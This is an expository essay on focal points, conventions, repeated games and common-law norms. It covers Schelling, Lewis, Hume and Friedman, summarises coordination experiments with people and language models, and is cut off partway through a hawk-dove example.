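# Schelling points and common-law norms: how they hold cooperation together, why they are hard to change, and when they would stop mattering

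## Coordination games, conventions and common law: the basic ideas

A Schelling point, or focal point, is an outcome that people expect one another to choose because it stands out to all of them. For example, two friends who lose each other in a shop might both walk to the main entrance. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations where the result of one person's choice depends on what others choose, and it has spread into philosophy, economics and law. Much of social order seems to rest on such expectations. People keep to one side of the road, accept banknotes and leave their neighbours' tools alone partly because they expect others to do the same. Common-law rules, which judges build up case by case, add to these shared expectations because people who know how judges decided earlier disputes can guess how they will decide similar ones.

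### Two small games

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that roughly measures how much a player likes the result. For example, two drivers, A and B, meet on a narrow road. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
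| A keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two drivers approaching each other don't care which side of the road they use, as long as both keep left or both keep right. Each of these outcomes is a Nash equilibrium (named after the mathematician John Nash), meaning that neither driver can gain by changing alone. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), offered a test: in an equilibrium, nobody regrets their own choice after learning what the others chose. A combination of choices can pass this test even if everyone would have been better off had everyone acted differently.

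The driving game is one of pure coordination, because the players' interests coincide completely. Often they coincide only in part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) has the example of two people who want to dine together, where A prefers Luigi's and B prefers Fabio's:

| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| A goes to Luigi's | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A goes to Fabio's | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

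There are again two equilibria, but the players disagree about which one they want. Each would still rather give in than eat alone. Suppose they try to be fair by choosing at random, each leaning towards their own favourite, so that A picks Luigi's two times in three and B picks it one time in three. This is also an equilibrium, but they meet only four times in nine, and each expects a payoff of 2/3, which is less than the 1 that either would get by giving in. If they both watch the same coin, and go to Luigi's on heads and Fabio's on tails, they always meet and each expects 3/2. A signal visible to both players can therefore raise both their payoffs a lot, even when it has nothing to do with restaurants.

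### How repetition turns cooperation into coordination

The usual model of cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma, which does not look like a coordination problem at first. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* illustrates it with two building firms bidding for city contracts. A firm cooperates by bidding high and defects by undercutting the other.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
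| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by defecting whatever B does (5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if B defects), and the same is true for B. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both firms would prefer mutual cooperation. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume described a similar problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) presents as a game. Two farmers have corn that ripens at different times, and each needs the other's help to harvest it. The farmer whose corn ripens later realises that once she has helped her neighbour, he will have no reason to help her. So she stays at home, and both lose part of their crop.

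Matters change if the players will probably meet again. Let δ, the discount factor, be the chance that another round follows the present one. (It can equally stand for how much a payoff next round is worth today.) Suppose B follows a strategy that *Repeated Games* calls the grudger: cooperate until the other side defects, then defect for ever. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Discounted Repeated Games*, their lecture slides on the subject, use the more common name, grim trigger. A can now cooperate throughout, or defect at once and live with the consequences:

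- cooperating brings 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ);
- defecting brings 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation pays at least as well when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The top of the fraction is what A gains by cheating once. The bottom is the gap between the payoff from cheating and the payoff under punishment. The bigger the temptation, or the milder the punishment, the more the future has to matter. With these numbers it need not matter very much, since at δ = 0.5 the firms can expect only two rounds in all. The threat is credible because once both firms expect defection for ever, defecting is each one's best reply. The argument fails if both firms know which contract will be the last. They will then defect on it, which removes the reason to cooperate on the one before, and so on back to the start.

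The choice that each firm now faces is a choice between ways of playing the whole series. Leaving other strategies aside, and setting δ at 0.75, the average payoffs per round are these:

| | B is a grudger | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| A is a grudger | 3, 3 | 0.75, 2 |
| A always defects | 2, 0.75 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game. Each firm does best by matching the other, and there are two ways to match, one of them much better for both. A's choice therefore depends on what she expects B to do. She should play the grudger if she thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that B will too. At δ = 0.6 she needs to think the chance is even, and at exactly 0.5 she needs to be certain. Cooperation becomes possible at the threshold just derived, but players who are unsure of each other may need a δ well above it.

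How much confidence people need also depends on how much they would lose if coordination failed. Lewis imagined a millionaire who offers to divide his fortune among a thousand men if every one of them sends him $10, but keeps whatever he was sent if even one does not. All thousand would gain if everyone paid. Lewis was sure that the millionaire would never have to divide his fortune, and said he would keep his own $10.

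Repetition also creates many more equilibria than two. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any pattern of play that leaves everyone better off than the one-shot equilibrium does. *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives a simple version. The proof uses the same threat as before, that after any breach the players will return to the one-shot equilibrium for good. The pattern need not be fair. Suppose firm A undercuts on every third contract and B puts up with it, while both bid high on the rest. A averages about 3.67 per round and B averages 2. B has reason to resent this, but 2 is still better than the 1 it would get in the one-shot equilibrium, so the threat will hold B to the arrangement if both firms care enough about the future.

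Repeated play can thus explain how cooperation survives without outside enforcement, but not why people settle on one form of cooperation when many others would also have been stable. Something other than the payoffs must determine which form prevails.

### Hume, Schelling and Lewis

Hume came close to the modern answer in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In his example, two men rowing a boat pull in time without promising to, because each adjusts his stroke to the one he expects from the other. Hume thought that property arose in much the same way. Possessions are scarce and easily taken, so everyone's holdings are at risk. Each person sees that it is in his interest to leave other people's goods alone, provided they leave his alone. The rule takes hold slowly as people experience the trouble that breaking it causes, and that experience also makes them more confident about how others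 will behave.

Hume insisted that this does not rest on a promise, because promising itself works only because people expect one another to keep their promises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies this argument as his basic objection to Thomas Hobbes, who had derived government from a contract. In *The Evolution of Social Norms*, the economist H. Peyton Young (2015) finds three modern ideas in Hume's passage: norms are equilibria of repeated games, people arrive at them by learning, and much of economic and social life depends on them.

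The convention that Hume described leaves people with what they already hold, but plenty of other divisions would keep the peace as well if everyone expected them. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained how people settle on one option among many. His opening example is a husband and wife who lose each other in a department store with no agreed meeting place. It doesn't help the husband to ask where his wife would like to go, because she will go wherever she thinks he will look for her, and he knows it. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too. Schelling called such a place a focal point, and his informal surveys suggested that people find one far more often than they would by chance.

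A focal point is prominent, or salient, and in some way unique. The lost-property desk can serve as a meeting place in a store that has only one. Prominence also depends on the people involved. Schelling remarked that ordinary people lost in a circular area might all head for the centre, while only mathematicians could hope to meet at the centre of gravity of an irregular one. A focal point can also settle a conflict of interest, though not necessarily fairly. If two parachutists without radios have a map that shows a single house, both will head for the house, and the one who landed farther away will do most of the walking. He may think this unjust, but he cannot propose anything else. Schelling saw the same effect in ordinary bargaining, where people can talk freely but still tend towards round numbers, equal shares, old boundaries and the terms of the last settlement.

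A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows that, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every student in a class has privately heard that the teacher will be late, and each may believe that nobody else has heard. Then one of them mentions it aloud. Nobody learns anything new about the teacher, but each student now knows that the others know, and this kind of knowledge can determine whether people manage to coordinate.

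Lewis put these pieces together. On his definition, a regularity in how the members of a population behave in some recurring situation is a convention if the following conditions hold and it is common knowledge that they hold:

1. everyone conforms to the regularity;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
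4. given that all but one person conform, everyone wants the last person to conform as well;
5. some other regularity, incompatible with this one, would have attracted the same kind of preference if people had been following it instead.

The last condition captures what is arbitrary about conventions. Driving on the right is a convention because driving on the left would also have worked. Eating is not a convention, since people have no alternative to it.

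Critics have challenged nearly every clause of Lewis's definition. Lewis himself came to allow occasional exceptions to the first. The common-knowledge requirement seems too demanding for finite minds, and Lewis conceded that people rarely hold expectations beyond about the fourth layer. He replied that people need only have reason to hold the higher-layer beliefs if they thought the matter through. A different objection matters more for the property rules that interested Hume. The economist Robert Sugden points out that when two people want the same object, "fight if you already hold it, give way if you don't" can be an equilibrium, as long as each would lose more by fighting than by giving way. But the holder does not want everyone else to follow the rule strictly, because he would prefer that they gave way to him even when the object was theirs. A self-enforcing rule of possession may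 therefore not count as a convention under Lewis's strict definition. For property, promises and peace, it is more useful to define a convention loosely, as a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, where another regularity would have served.

Lewis's account of how conventions persist has held up better. He argued that precedent is another kind of salience, because a solution stands out when people reached it last time. Sugden clearly reconstructs Lewis's favourite case in *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*. Local telephone calls in Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut off after three minutes, and by convention the original caller rang back. A resident whose call drops remembers that this has always worked, supposes that the other party remembers it too, and follows the convention, which adds another precedent. No two dropped calls are identical,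 so the method works only if people notice the same resemblances between old cases and new ones. The account explains how a convention survives once it exists, but not how it began.

### From convention to statute

A norm is a rule of behaviour that people follow because others follow it and, often, because others disapprove of those who break it. Many conventions become norms. Lewis argued that this happens because a person who breaks a convention acts against what others expected and wanted, and they hold it against him. Disapproval matters most when following the rule goes against someone's immediate interest. Young notes that nobody has to punish people for using words in odd senses, because failing to communicate is enough to deter them, whereas duelling needed the threat of disgrace to persist.

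A custom is a norm that develops through long practice in a community without anyone laying it down. Common law is law that courts make case by case, with earlier decisions guiding or binding later ones. A decision that has this effect is called a precedent, which is a more official sense of the word than Lewis's. A statute is a rule that a legislature enacts in fixed words and can repeal in the same way.

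The same rule can be a habit, a custom and a law in turn. Sugden lists three conventions that drivers have followed at crossroads in various places: priority goes to the first driver to arrive, the driver on the more important road, or the driver coming from the right. Any of these could begin as a local habit and become a custom, with drivers honking angrily at anyone who breaks it. A judge who has to decide which driver pays for a collision might then adopt the rule, and a legislature might later write it into a traffic code. Each step gives people another reason to expect others to follow the rule. The original reason, that it is dangerous to be the only driver following a different rule, remains.

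That reason also makes such rules hard to replace. Suppose that everyone on the narrow road keeps left for a payoff of 1, but cars have changed and everyone keeping right would now be worth 3 to each driver. They may all know this and want the change, but a driver who switches alone gets 0. She does better to keep left until she expects more than a quarter of the oncoming traffic to have switched, and the other drivers are waiting for the same thing. Drivers keep left because they correctly predict that others will, and privately convincing each of them that keeping right would be better does not change that prediction. A good argument might move them if they kept left only out of habit or ignorance.

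Schelling suspected that this kind of coordination explains the stability of institutions and traditions in general. The traditional rule for settling a conflict is the only one that everybody can expect everybody else to have in mind, so people follow it by default. They can keep following it after it has stopped serving its purpose. One of his examples was the rule against ending a sentence with a preposition, which had lost whatever authority it once had, but which people still followed because they expected others to notice if they broke it.

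## How people who cannot communicate settle on the same outcome

Precedent cannot guide people who face a coordination problem for the first time. They need something else that stands out to all of them. The economist David Friedman (1994), in *A Positive Account of Property Rights*, used a small puzzle to explain how they might find it. Two people separately see the following list, and win a reward if they choose the same number:

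2, 5, 9, 25, 69, 73, 82, 96, 100, 126, 150

Two people choosing at random from the list would match one time in eleven. Mathematicians would notice that it contains three primes (2, 5 and 73) and three perfect squares (9, 25 and 100), but this helps only a little. If both decide on a prime and pick one at random, they match one time in three. If each is as likely to try the squares as the primes, they match one time in six. They need a description that fits only one number. "Even prime" fits only 2, so Friedman expected two mathematicians to choose 2. Other people would probably choose 100, which to a mathematician is just one of three squares. Illiterate players might agree on 69 because of its symmetrical shape.

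The players need to classify the options in the same way, and that classification has to leave one option in a class of its own. A mathematician who knows that her partner is not one should therefore choose 100. Friedman added that conversation could change the answer even if the players had not yet seen the list, since talking about the curious properties of primes might lead them both to choose 2.

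He also argued that players succeed at this game because their reasoning is limited. "To a mind of sufficient scope every number is unique," he wrote. For instance, 126 is the number of ways to choose four things out of nine, and 73 is the twenty-first prime, and its digits multiply to 21. A player who saw every such fact would have a reason to choose each of the eleven numbers. Ordinary people match because they think of only a few classifications, and tend to think of the same few. This doesn't show that cleverer players would do worse, because they might agree on which facts are simplest or work out what an ordinary player would choose. But they would need a shared sense of simplicity or knowledge of ordinary players, and reasoning power alone provides neither.

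Schelling had seen in his own informal trials how much uniqueness matters. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house as a meeting place would all have met, while the four who chose a crossroads picked four different ones. When he told people to meet somebody in New York without having agreed on a place or an hour, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all of those chose noon. He thought this might reflect where his respondents were, in New Haven, Connecticut. When he asked for any positive number, two-fifths wrote 1. People did less well when several options stood out. Given a list of six numbers, slightly more people chose 7 than 100, and 13 came third, so many pairs would have chosen different numbers. Schelling thought that logic helped in these games, but usually only after imagination had found something to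 work on, and he suspected that poets might play them better than logicians.

### The coordination index

Researchers measure success in such games with the coordination index, which is the chance that two people drawn at random from a group have made the same choice. If n people play, and m_j of them choose option j, the index is

c = Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

The bottom of the fraction counts the ways to draw one player and then another, and the top counts the draws that produce a match. In Schelling's simplest trial, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails, which gives

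c = (36 × 35 + 6 × 5) / (42 × 41) = 1,290 / 1,722 ≈ 0.75.

People tossing coins would match half the time. Multiplying c by the number of options gives the normalised index, which is about 1.5 here. The index equals 1 when people match no more often than they would by chance, so it can be used to compare questions with different numbers of options.

A high index doesn't prove that people have thought about each other, because heads may simply be the first word that comes to mind. So in 1994 Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden compared people who had no reason to match with people who were trying to. They distinguished three ways an answer can stand out. It has primary salience if it comes to people's minds anyway, secondary salience if people expect it to come to others' minds, and what they called Schelling salience if some rule for choosing picks it out uniquely, whether or not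 anyone would have thought of it first.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) adapted this design for 301 Americans, who answered twelve open questions such as "name a city" or "name a colour". Two people drawn at random gave the same answer 14% of the time when they were just naming something and 31% of the time when they could earn a bonus by matching. A group of fifty gave about 32 different answers to the average question without the bonus and about 11 with it. People evidently adjust their answers to each other, as Mehta and her colleagues also found, though most pairs still failed to match.

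### Predicting a partner or finding a rule

Two leading theories try to explain how people make this adjustment. One, level-k theory, assigns each player a level. A level-0 player picks whatever appeals to her. A level-1 player expects her partner to be at level 0 and chooses the best reply, a level-2 player replies to level 1, and so on. (In cognitive hierarchy theory, a close relative, each player expects a mixture of the levels below her own.) When the aim is simply to match, the best reply is to copy the choice you expect from your partner, so everyone above level 0 should choose whatever they think most people would pick spontaneously.

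A player who uses team reasoning starts by asking which rule would serve both players best if both followed it, rather than by predicting what her partner will do. She then follows that rule herself. "Choose the odd one out" is a good rule if there is only one odd one out, even if hardly anyone would pick that option on a whim.

Nicholas Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden tested level-k theory against team reasoning in 2010, with participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Some participants picked an option from a list and then guessed what somebody else had picked. Others tried to choose the same option as somebody else. If level-k theory is right, the guesses and the attempts to coordinate should be similar. In Nottingham they were. When one question offered Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome, 51% guessed Paris and 61% chose it when coordinating. In Amsterdam, one question offered Mannheim,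 Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. Mannheim is the only one that isn't a capital. Only 17% guessed that somebody else had picked it, but 44% chose it when coordinating, as team reasoning would suggest.

Bardsley and his colleagues concluded that people can tell which kind of reasoning a situation calls for, an ability that neither theory includes. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) were more skeptical in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*. They suspected that many more people would have chosen the odd one out if the other options had been less famous. To test this, they offered students in San Diego $5 for matching on one of three cards. Two cards named American presidents and the third named a Chinese city. Everyone shuffled their cards first so that card order could not serve as a cue. A separate group tried to agree on which card was different from the others.

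| Options | Guessed that a partner had picked the city | Chose the city to coordinate | Named the city as different | Normalised index when coordinating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce, Tianjin | 46% | 64% | 87% | 1.41 |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Shanghai | 51% | 38% | 92% | 0.98 |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Tianjin | 16% | 22% | 80% | 1.03 |

Most students could identify the city as the odd one out on every list when asked to look for it. But they used it to coordinate only when the presidents were obscure. When the presidents included Lincoln and Washington, the students did about as well as people choosing at random. Gneezy and Rottenstreich think that famous options distract people from looking for a rule and lead them to guess what will appeal to others. A good focal point can therefore go unused even when nearly everyone can find it,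 because each player must also expect the other to look for the same kind of focal point.

Researchers have not settled on either theory. In their review, *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (2020), Isoni, Sugden and Zheng judge that people may use different kinds of reasoning in different games. It is still unclear which kind is the default, or whether people notice focal points through quick intuition or careful thought.

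### Language models as players

Experiments with language models bear on this last question because experimenters can vary how long some models reason before answering. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) put the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to more than 20 models, running each question 90 times and varying the order of the options. Their main analysis covers seven models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families, whose trained parameters are public. When simply picking an option, the models agreed with one another more than people had. When asked to coordinate, they did about as well as the participants in Amsterdam but clearly worse than those in Nottingham.

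Aharon and colleagues attribute much of the gap to culture. People often converged on options that had a particular meaning for them. The models relied more on structural cues, such as an option's place in the list. On the Nottingham questions, they tended to choose whatever was central in some way.

Raising the GPT-oss models' reasoning setting from low to medium or high did not clearly improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger of the two models often produced an elaborate argument and then made an arbitrary choice, such as the first option, even though the experimenters had shuffled the list. This is roughly what one would expect from Friedman's argument, because thinking of more reasons to choose an option helps only if one's partner thinks of the same ones.

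One change of instructions worked better. When Aharon and colleagues asked the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models matched or surpassed human performance on both sets of questions. Neither asking for the option most salient to humans nor having the models reason through a list of features that make options stand out made much difference. The models evidently had enough cultural knowledge to coordinate but did not use it unless prompted, much as the students in San Diego could identify Tianjin as the odd one out and still not choose it. The human answers came from particular groups of people in two cities, so the same prompt might work less well for matching people elsewhere.

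The models did much better on open questions. Ballestero and colleagues asked both people and 16 models their twelve questions, and included a version that rewarded players for giving different answers. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

| | Just naming something | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
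| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Much of the models' advantage came from giving similar answers even when they weren't trying to match, probably because they had learned from similar data. But they also adjusted to the task. When asked to name any positive number, they said 1 about 6% of the time, compared with 79% when trying to match. Models that write out their reasoning matched about as often as those that don't. The models' similarity also makes it harder for them to choose differently from each other, which would matter if they were all choosing routes for drivers who wanted to avoid traffic.

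The two studies can be reconciled because their tasks differ. Most models would give the same answer to an open question even without trying to coordinate, but choosing from a short list of places may require particular local knowledge or spotting the odd one out.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 38 games. All the models scored between 0.62 and 0.85 on coordination, but their rates of cooperation in games like the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, depending largely on the developer. These models seem to share the ability to find a common outcome but differ widely in their willingness to give up an advantage. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

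### When one player gets more

In most of these games the players had no reason to prefer one match to another, but Schelling also tried some in which they did. In one, A would get $3 and B $2 if both chose heads, and the reverse if both chose tails. Sixteen of 22 A's chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 B's. Schelling took this as a success because most B's, knowing what their partners would expect, accepted the smaller prize. By the measure above the success was modest, since a random A and a random B would have matched 58% of the time, compared with 75% when the prizes were equal and 50% by chance.

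A stronger cue produced more agreement. Three players, A, B and C, each had to write the three letters in some order. If all three wrote the same order, the player whose letter came first would get $3, the second $2 and the third $1. Most wrote ABC, including 14 of the 16 C's, who stood to get the least. A trio drawn at random from these players would all have written ABC about 55% of the time, whereas three people who each picked an order at random would agree only once in 36 attempts on average.

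Nearly fifty years later, a more systematic test gave a less hopeful result. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, had pairs of people choose between X and Y. In one version a match on either letter paid both players $5. In the others one player got $5 and the other got slightly or much more. According to the instructions that Crawford and colleagues published in a web appendix, X favoured player 2 and Y favoured player 1. Isoni and colleagues report these results:

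| Larger prize | Players who chose X | Chance that a pair matched |
|---|---|---|
| $5 (equal prizes) | 76% | 64% |
| $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $10 | 48% | 47% |

When the two prizes differed by only ten cents, pairs matched less often than if they had tossed coins. This can happen only if players in the two roles lean towards different options. Suppose three-quarters of the players in one role choose X and only a quarter of those in the other role do. A pair then matches with probability (3/4 × 1/4) + (1/4 × 3/4) = 37.5%, which is close to what happened. When the larger prize was $5.10, the players who stood to gain more from X were less likely to choose it than their partners were. They seem to have been giving way to each other. When the larger prize was $6 or $10, pairs failed to match for the opposite reason, because most players in both roles held out for their own larger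 prize.

Level-k reasoning can produce both patterns. Suppose, for illustration, that a level-1 player thinks there is a 53% chance that her partner will go for the partner's own larger prize. If she gives way, she gets $5 with probability 0.53, or $2.65 on average. If she insists on her own favourite, she gets the larger prize with probability 0.47, which is worth $2.40 on average when that prize is $5.10 and $2.82 when it is $6. She should therefore give way when the prizes differ by ten cents and insist when they differ by a dollar. If her partner reasons the same way, they will fail to coordinate in both cases. Crawford and his co-authors thought that a full explanation would also need team reasoning.

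Isoni and colleagues describe a later experiment in which tripling all the payoffs led more people to choose the salient option when the prizes were equal, but not when they were unequal.

The cue partly determines how far this limit extends. In 2013, Isoni and three co-authors designed a game that looks more like a dispute over property. Two players have bases on opposite sides of a nine-by-nine grid with discs worth money on it. Each player privately claims discs. If both claim the same disc, they both get nothing. Otherwise, each gets what she claimed. In some versions, each player has one disc near her base, so "take the closer one" is an obvious rule. In others, the discs' positions favour neither player. The table shows how much of the available money the players could expect to collect between them.

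| Value of the two discs | One disc close to each player | Positions give no such cue |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84% | 47% |
| 6 and 5 | 65% | 49% |
| 8 and 3 | 51% | 46% |
| 10 and 1 | 37% | 35% |

Here the focal point weakens gradually. A small inequality makes the rule of closeness less effective, and a tenfold inequality makes it almost useless. Closeness may be more robust than the letter X because it suggests which disc belongs to whom.

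Unequal prizes could make coordination harder because people resent getting less, or because the two players want different outcomes. Isoni and colleagues separated these explanations with a story about a couple trying to meet for dinner. In one version the wife prefers pizza and the husband curry, which is the same problem as the choice between Luigi's and Fabio's. In the other they must choose between two pizzerias, so she will enjoy the meal more than he will wherever they meet. People matched more often in the pizzeria version, even when one player got 17 and the other only 4. Resentment makes coordination somewhat harder, but conflict over where to meet makes it harder still. Hiding information about who would gain from what doesn't help either. In another experiment, people who did not know all the values of the discs were less likely to claim the close one.

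Aharon and colleagues had GPT-oss models play a variant of the disc game against the recorded choices of university students. The larger model behaved much like a simple strategy that gives each disc to the closer player. Both models averaged a payoff of roughly 28.5, but the students averaged 18.8 with the smaller model and 32.0 with the larger one, because fewer discs ended up in dispute. As with the lists of cities, longer reasoning made no difference.

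A conspicuous cue may also conflict with people's ideas about how to divide things. In a 1992 experiment by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, two players could share £10 if they pooled their cards to make four aces. When one player contributed three aces and the other contributed one, two obvious splits were £7.50 to £2.50, in proportion to the aces, and £5 each. About half of the players in each role asked for £5. A third of those with one ace asked for £2.50, but only 12% of those with three asked for £7.50. Many players with three aces asked for less than their proportional share, perhaps because they feared that their partners would insist on an equal split.

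Schelling found that irrelevant information can change which outcome people settle on. He asked pairs of people with incomes of $100 and $150 to share a $25 tax without communicating, and most settled on paying $10 and $15, in proportion to their incomes. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most switched to an equal split. Schelling thought the extra facts made the incomes stand out less, which left only the cruder idea of equality.

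Schelling believed that focal points matter even when people can talk, and Friedman explained why. Two people dividing a dollar can talk, but each has a reason to exaggerate the least she would accept, so neither can believe the other. They are likely to settle on half each, because a player who gives up that unique division has no idea where the bargaining will end. The evidence supports this view only in part. When Isoni and his co-authors gave players 90 seconds to see and revise each other's claims, the players first made sure that no money went unclaimed, then made the shares as equal as they could. The closeness of the discs affected only who got the larger share when the shares could not be equal. People may choose equal division because it is a focal point or because they think it fair, and it is hard to tell these motives apart.

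Rules about property, priority and liability usually have winners and losers, so they resemble these unequal games more than calling heads or tails. The experiments suggest that such a rule may not take hold even if it is easy to notice. The loser must also be willing to give way, and the winner must be confident enough to insist. But most of the experiments are single encounters between strangers, who have no precedent to follow, so the limit that Crawford and his colleagues found probably applies more to how unequal rules begin than to how they last.

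Cues that point to a person seem to work better than cues that point to an option. In a 1993 experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues, if two players made matching choices, one got 600 points and the other got 200, and the choice they matched on determined who got more. Pairs settled on the outcome that favoured a particular player 19% of the time. This rose to 62% when that player chose first, even though her partner could not see her choice, and to 96% when she could send a non-binding message announcing her choice. Isoni and colleagues suggest that such a cue may settle a conflict more easily because it directly identifies who gets more. Familiar rules such as "whoever was there first keeps it" also identify who gets more, and a judge or a legislature that names the winner may have a similar effect.

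People may also coordinate by using differences that nobody would defend as the basis for a rule. Håkan Holm told Swedish students whether their partner in a game of this kind was a man or a woman. Both men and women held out for the larger prize more often when their partner was a woman. This helped mixed pairs to match, on terms that favored the man, but made pairs of women more likely to end up with nothing. In an American sample, only the women behaved this way. The experiment cannot show whether the students were using gender to coordinate or acting on their attitudes to women.

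## How boundaries and promises hold without a court

Most of the players in these experiments had only a small prize to lose. Neighbours who dispute a field can rob or injure each other, and in what Hobbes called the state of nature, no court would stop them or enforce an agreement that would help them both. Friedman doubted that police and judges could fully solve this problem, because they are people too and also need a reason to follow the rules. In *A Positive Account of Property Rights*, he tried to explain property without assuming law or morality. In *A Positive Account of Rights*, written later for Cato Unbound, he used the word "right" descriptively. A person has a right not to be killed, in this sense, if the consequences of killing her are bad enough that others probably won't do it.

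### Two neighbours and a stream

Friedman begins with two neighbours. Each can spend resources to steal from the other or hurt her, and each also spends resources on defence. Both would gain by agreeing on who owns what and leaving each other alone. But many agreements would achieve this, and each wants one that favours herself. Each may threaten to keep fighting unless she gets it, but neither can believe the other's threat, just as two people dividing a dollar cannot believe each other's demands. If they are about equally strong and a stream runs between their farms, they will probably accept the stream as the boundary, with neither paying the other.

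Suppose one of them is slightly stronger and asks for a small tribute, pointing out that her neighbour would lose less by paying than by fighting. The neighbour can reply that once she pays anything, the demands will have no natural stopping point. If she paid, she would lose the tribute and also the only boundary that both of them recognise. She might face larger demands later, or have to fight over them anyway. Her refusal is therefore believable even if she would lose more by fighting than by paying this year's tribute.

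In a later version of the argument, Friedman imagines a suburban neighbour who threatens to throw his rubbish over the fence every week unless he receives $5. Clearing it up would cost $10 or $20 a week, and getting the city to act would cost considerably more, so paying looks cheapest. Friedman expects most people to refuse anyway. If they paid, the neighbour could ask for more, and other people could threaten them with other nuisances. The neighbour might try to match their stubbornness by swearing to keep dumping rubbish until he got his $5, whatever the consequences for himself. Friedman thinks nobody would believe him, because paying nothing is a unique outcome, unlike paying $5.

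This last step depends on what the two people have in mind. A tenth of the harvest, or whatever their parents used to pay, might also stand out, and people have paid tithes and customary dues for centuries. Friedman observes that people pay the tax collector and fight the burglar. He regards the two as morally equivalent, but he treats them differently because he knows which demands other people will resist. So refusing all tribute is the likely result between two neighbours with no such history, but it isn't a general law.

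A person who has refused a demand may still be tempted to give in when the fight begins. The fear of further demands does not always remove the temptation, since an aggressor might be able to promise secrecy or limit what he can ask for later. Friedman borrows an answer from the economist Robert Frank: people who are known never to back down receive fewer threats. It would be best to seem stubborn and give in when necessary, but people are not very good at hiding what they are like. They may therefore do better by really being stubborn, even though they will sometimes fight when surrender would have been less harmful. Many birds and fish seem to rely on something similar. The farther an intruder comes into an animal's territory, the more fiercely the owner fights, and the intruder usually retreats.

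### How an agreement enforces itself

Once the neighbours have agreed on a boundary, the agreement itself becomes a focal point, a unique outcome that both have in mind, however they reached it. Each can now credibly threaten to resume fighting if the other breaches it even slightly, for the same reason that she could credibly refuse a small tribute.

Friedman argues that later contracts work in the same way. Suppose that a woman promises her neighbour a bushel of apples if he cuts down a tree that is shading her orchard. He cuts it down, and she refuses to hand over the apples. He then threatens to cut down the orchard unless he gets them. The deal hasn't changed his strength or her ability to defend her trees, but she has more reason to believe his threat than she would have had before it. He is now demanding what both of them know she promised, instead of apples that both regarded as hers,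 so he has more reason to carry out the threat and she has less reason to resist it.

The usual explanation is reputation. She pays so that people will trust her promises, and he punishes her so that people will keep their promises to him. Friedman accepts that this may be true, but gives two reasons why it cannot be the whole explanation. First, a reputation for consistency depends on what people regard as consistent. "Always enforce a contract" is a complete strategy, but so is "back down the first, third and fifth times, and fight the second, fourth and sixth", and logic alone does not make either more consistent than the other. People recognise the first as a policy because of how they classify actions. Second, the man with the axe could equally well want a reputation for carrying out extortion. He could leave the shade tree standing and threaten the orchard until he got some apples.

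In the repeated games described earlier, a threat to defect forever after a breach also works only if the players already agree on what counts as a breach. Friedman explains this agreement by their shared ways of classifying actions. The future still matters in his argument, however. If the man with the axe were leaving the valley for good the next day, he would gain little by destroying the orchard, and its owner would know that.

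### When the possessor fights and the newcomer yields

A stream can divide land, but people also need a way to settle who gets a tool, a fruit tree or a good fishing spot. A common rule is that whoever already has it keeps it. The biologist John Maynard Smith used a model called the hawk-dove game to show how such a rule could be stable in contests between animals, and Sugden applied the analysis to human property in *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986).

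Suppose two players want a prize worth 50. If both fight, each is equally likely to win the prize or to suffer an injury worth −100, so each has an expected payoff of (50 − 100)/2 = −25. If only one fights, she takes the prize. If neither fights, they share it.

| | B fights | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A fights | −25, −25 | 50, 0 |
| A yields | 0, 50 | 25, 25 |

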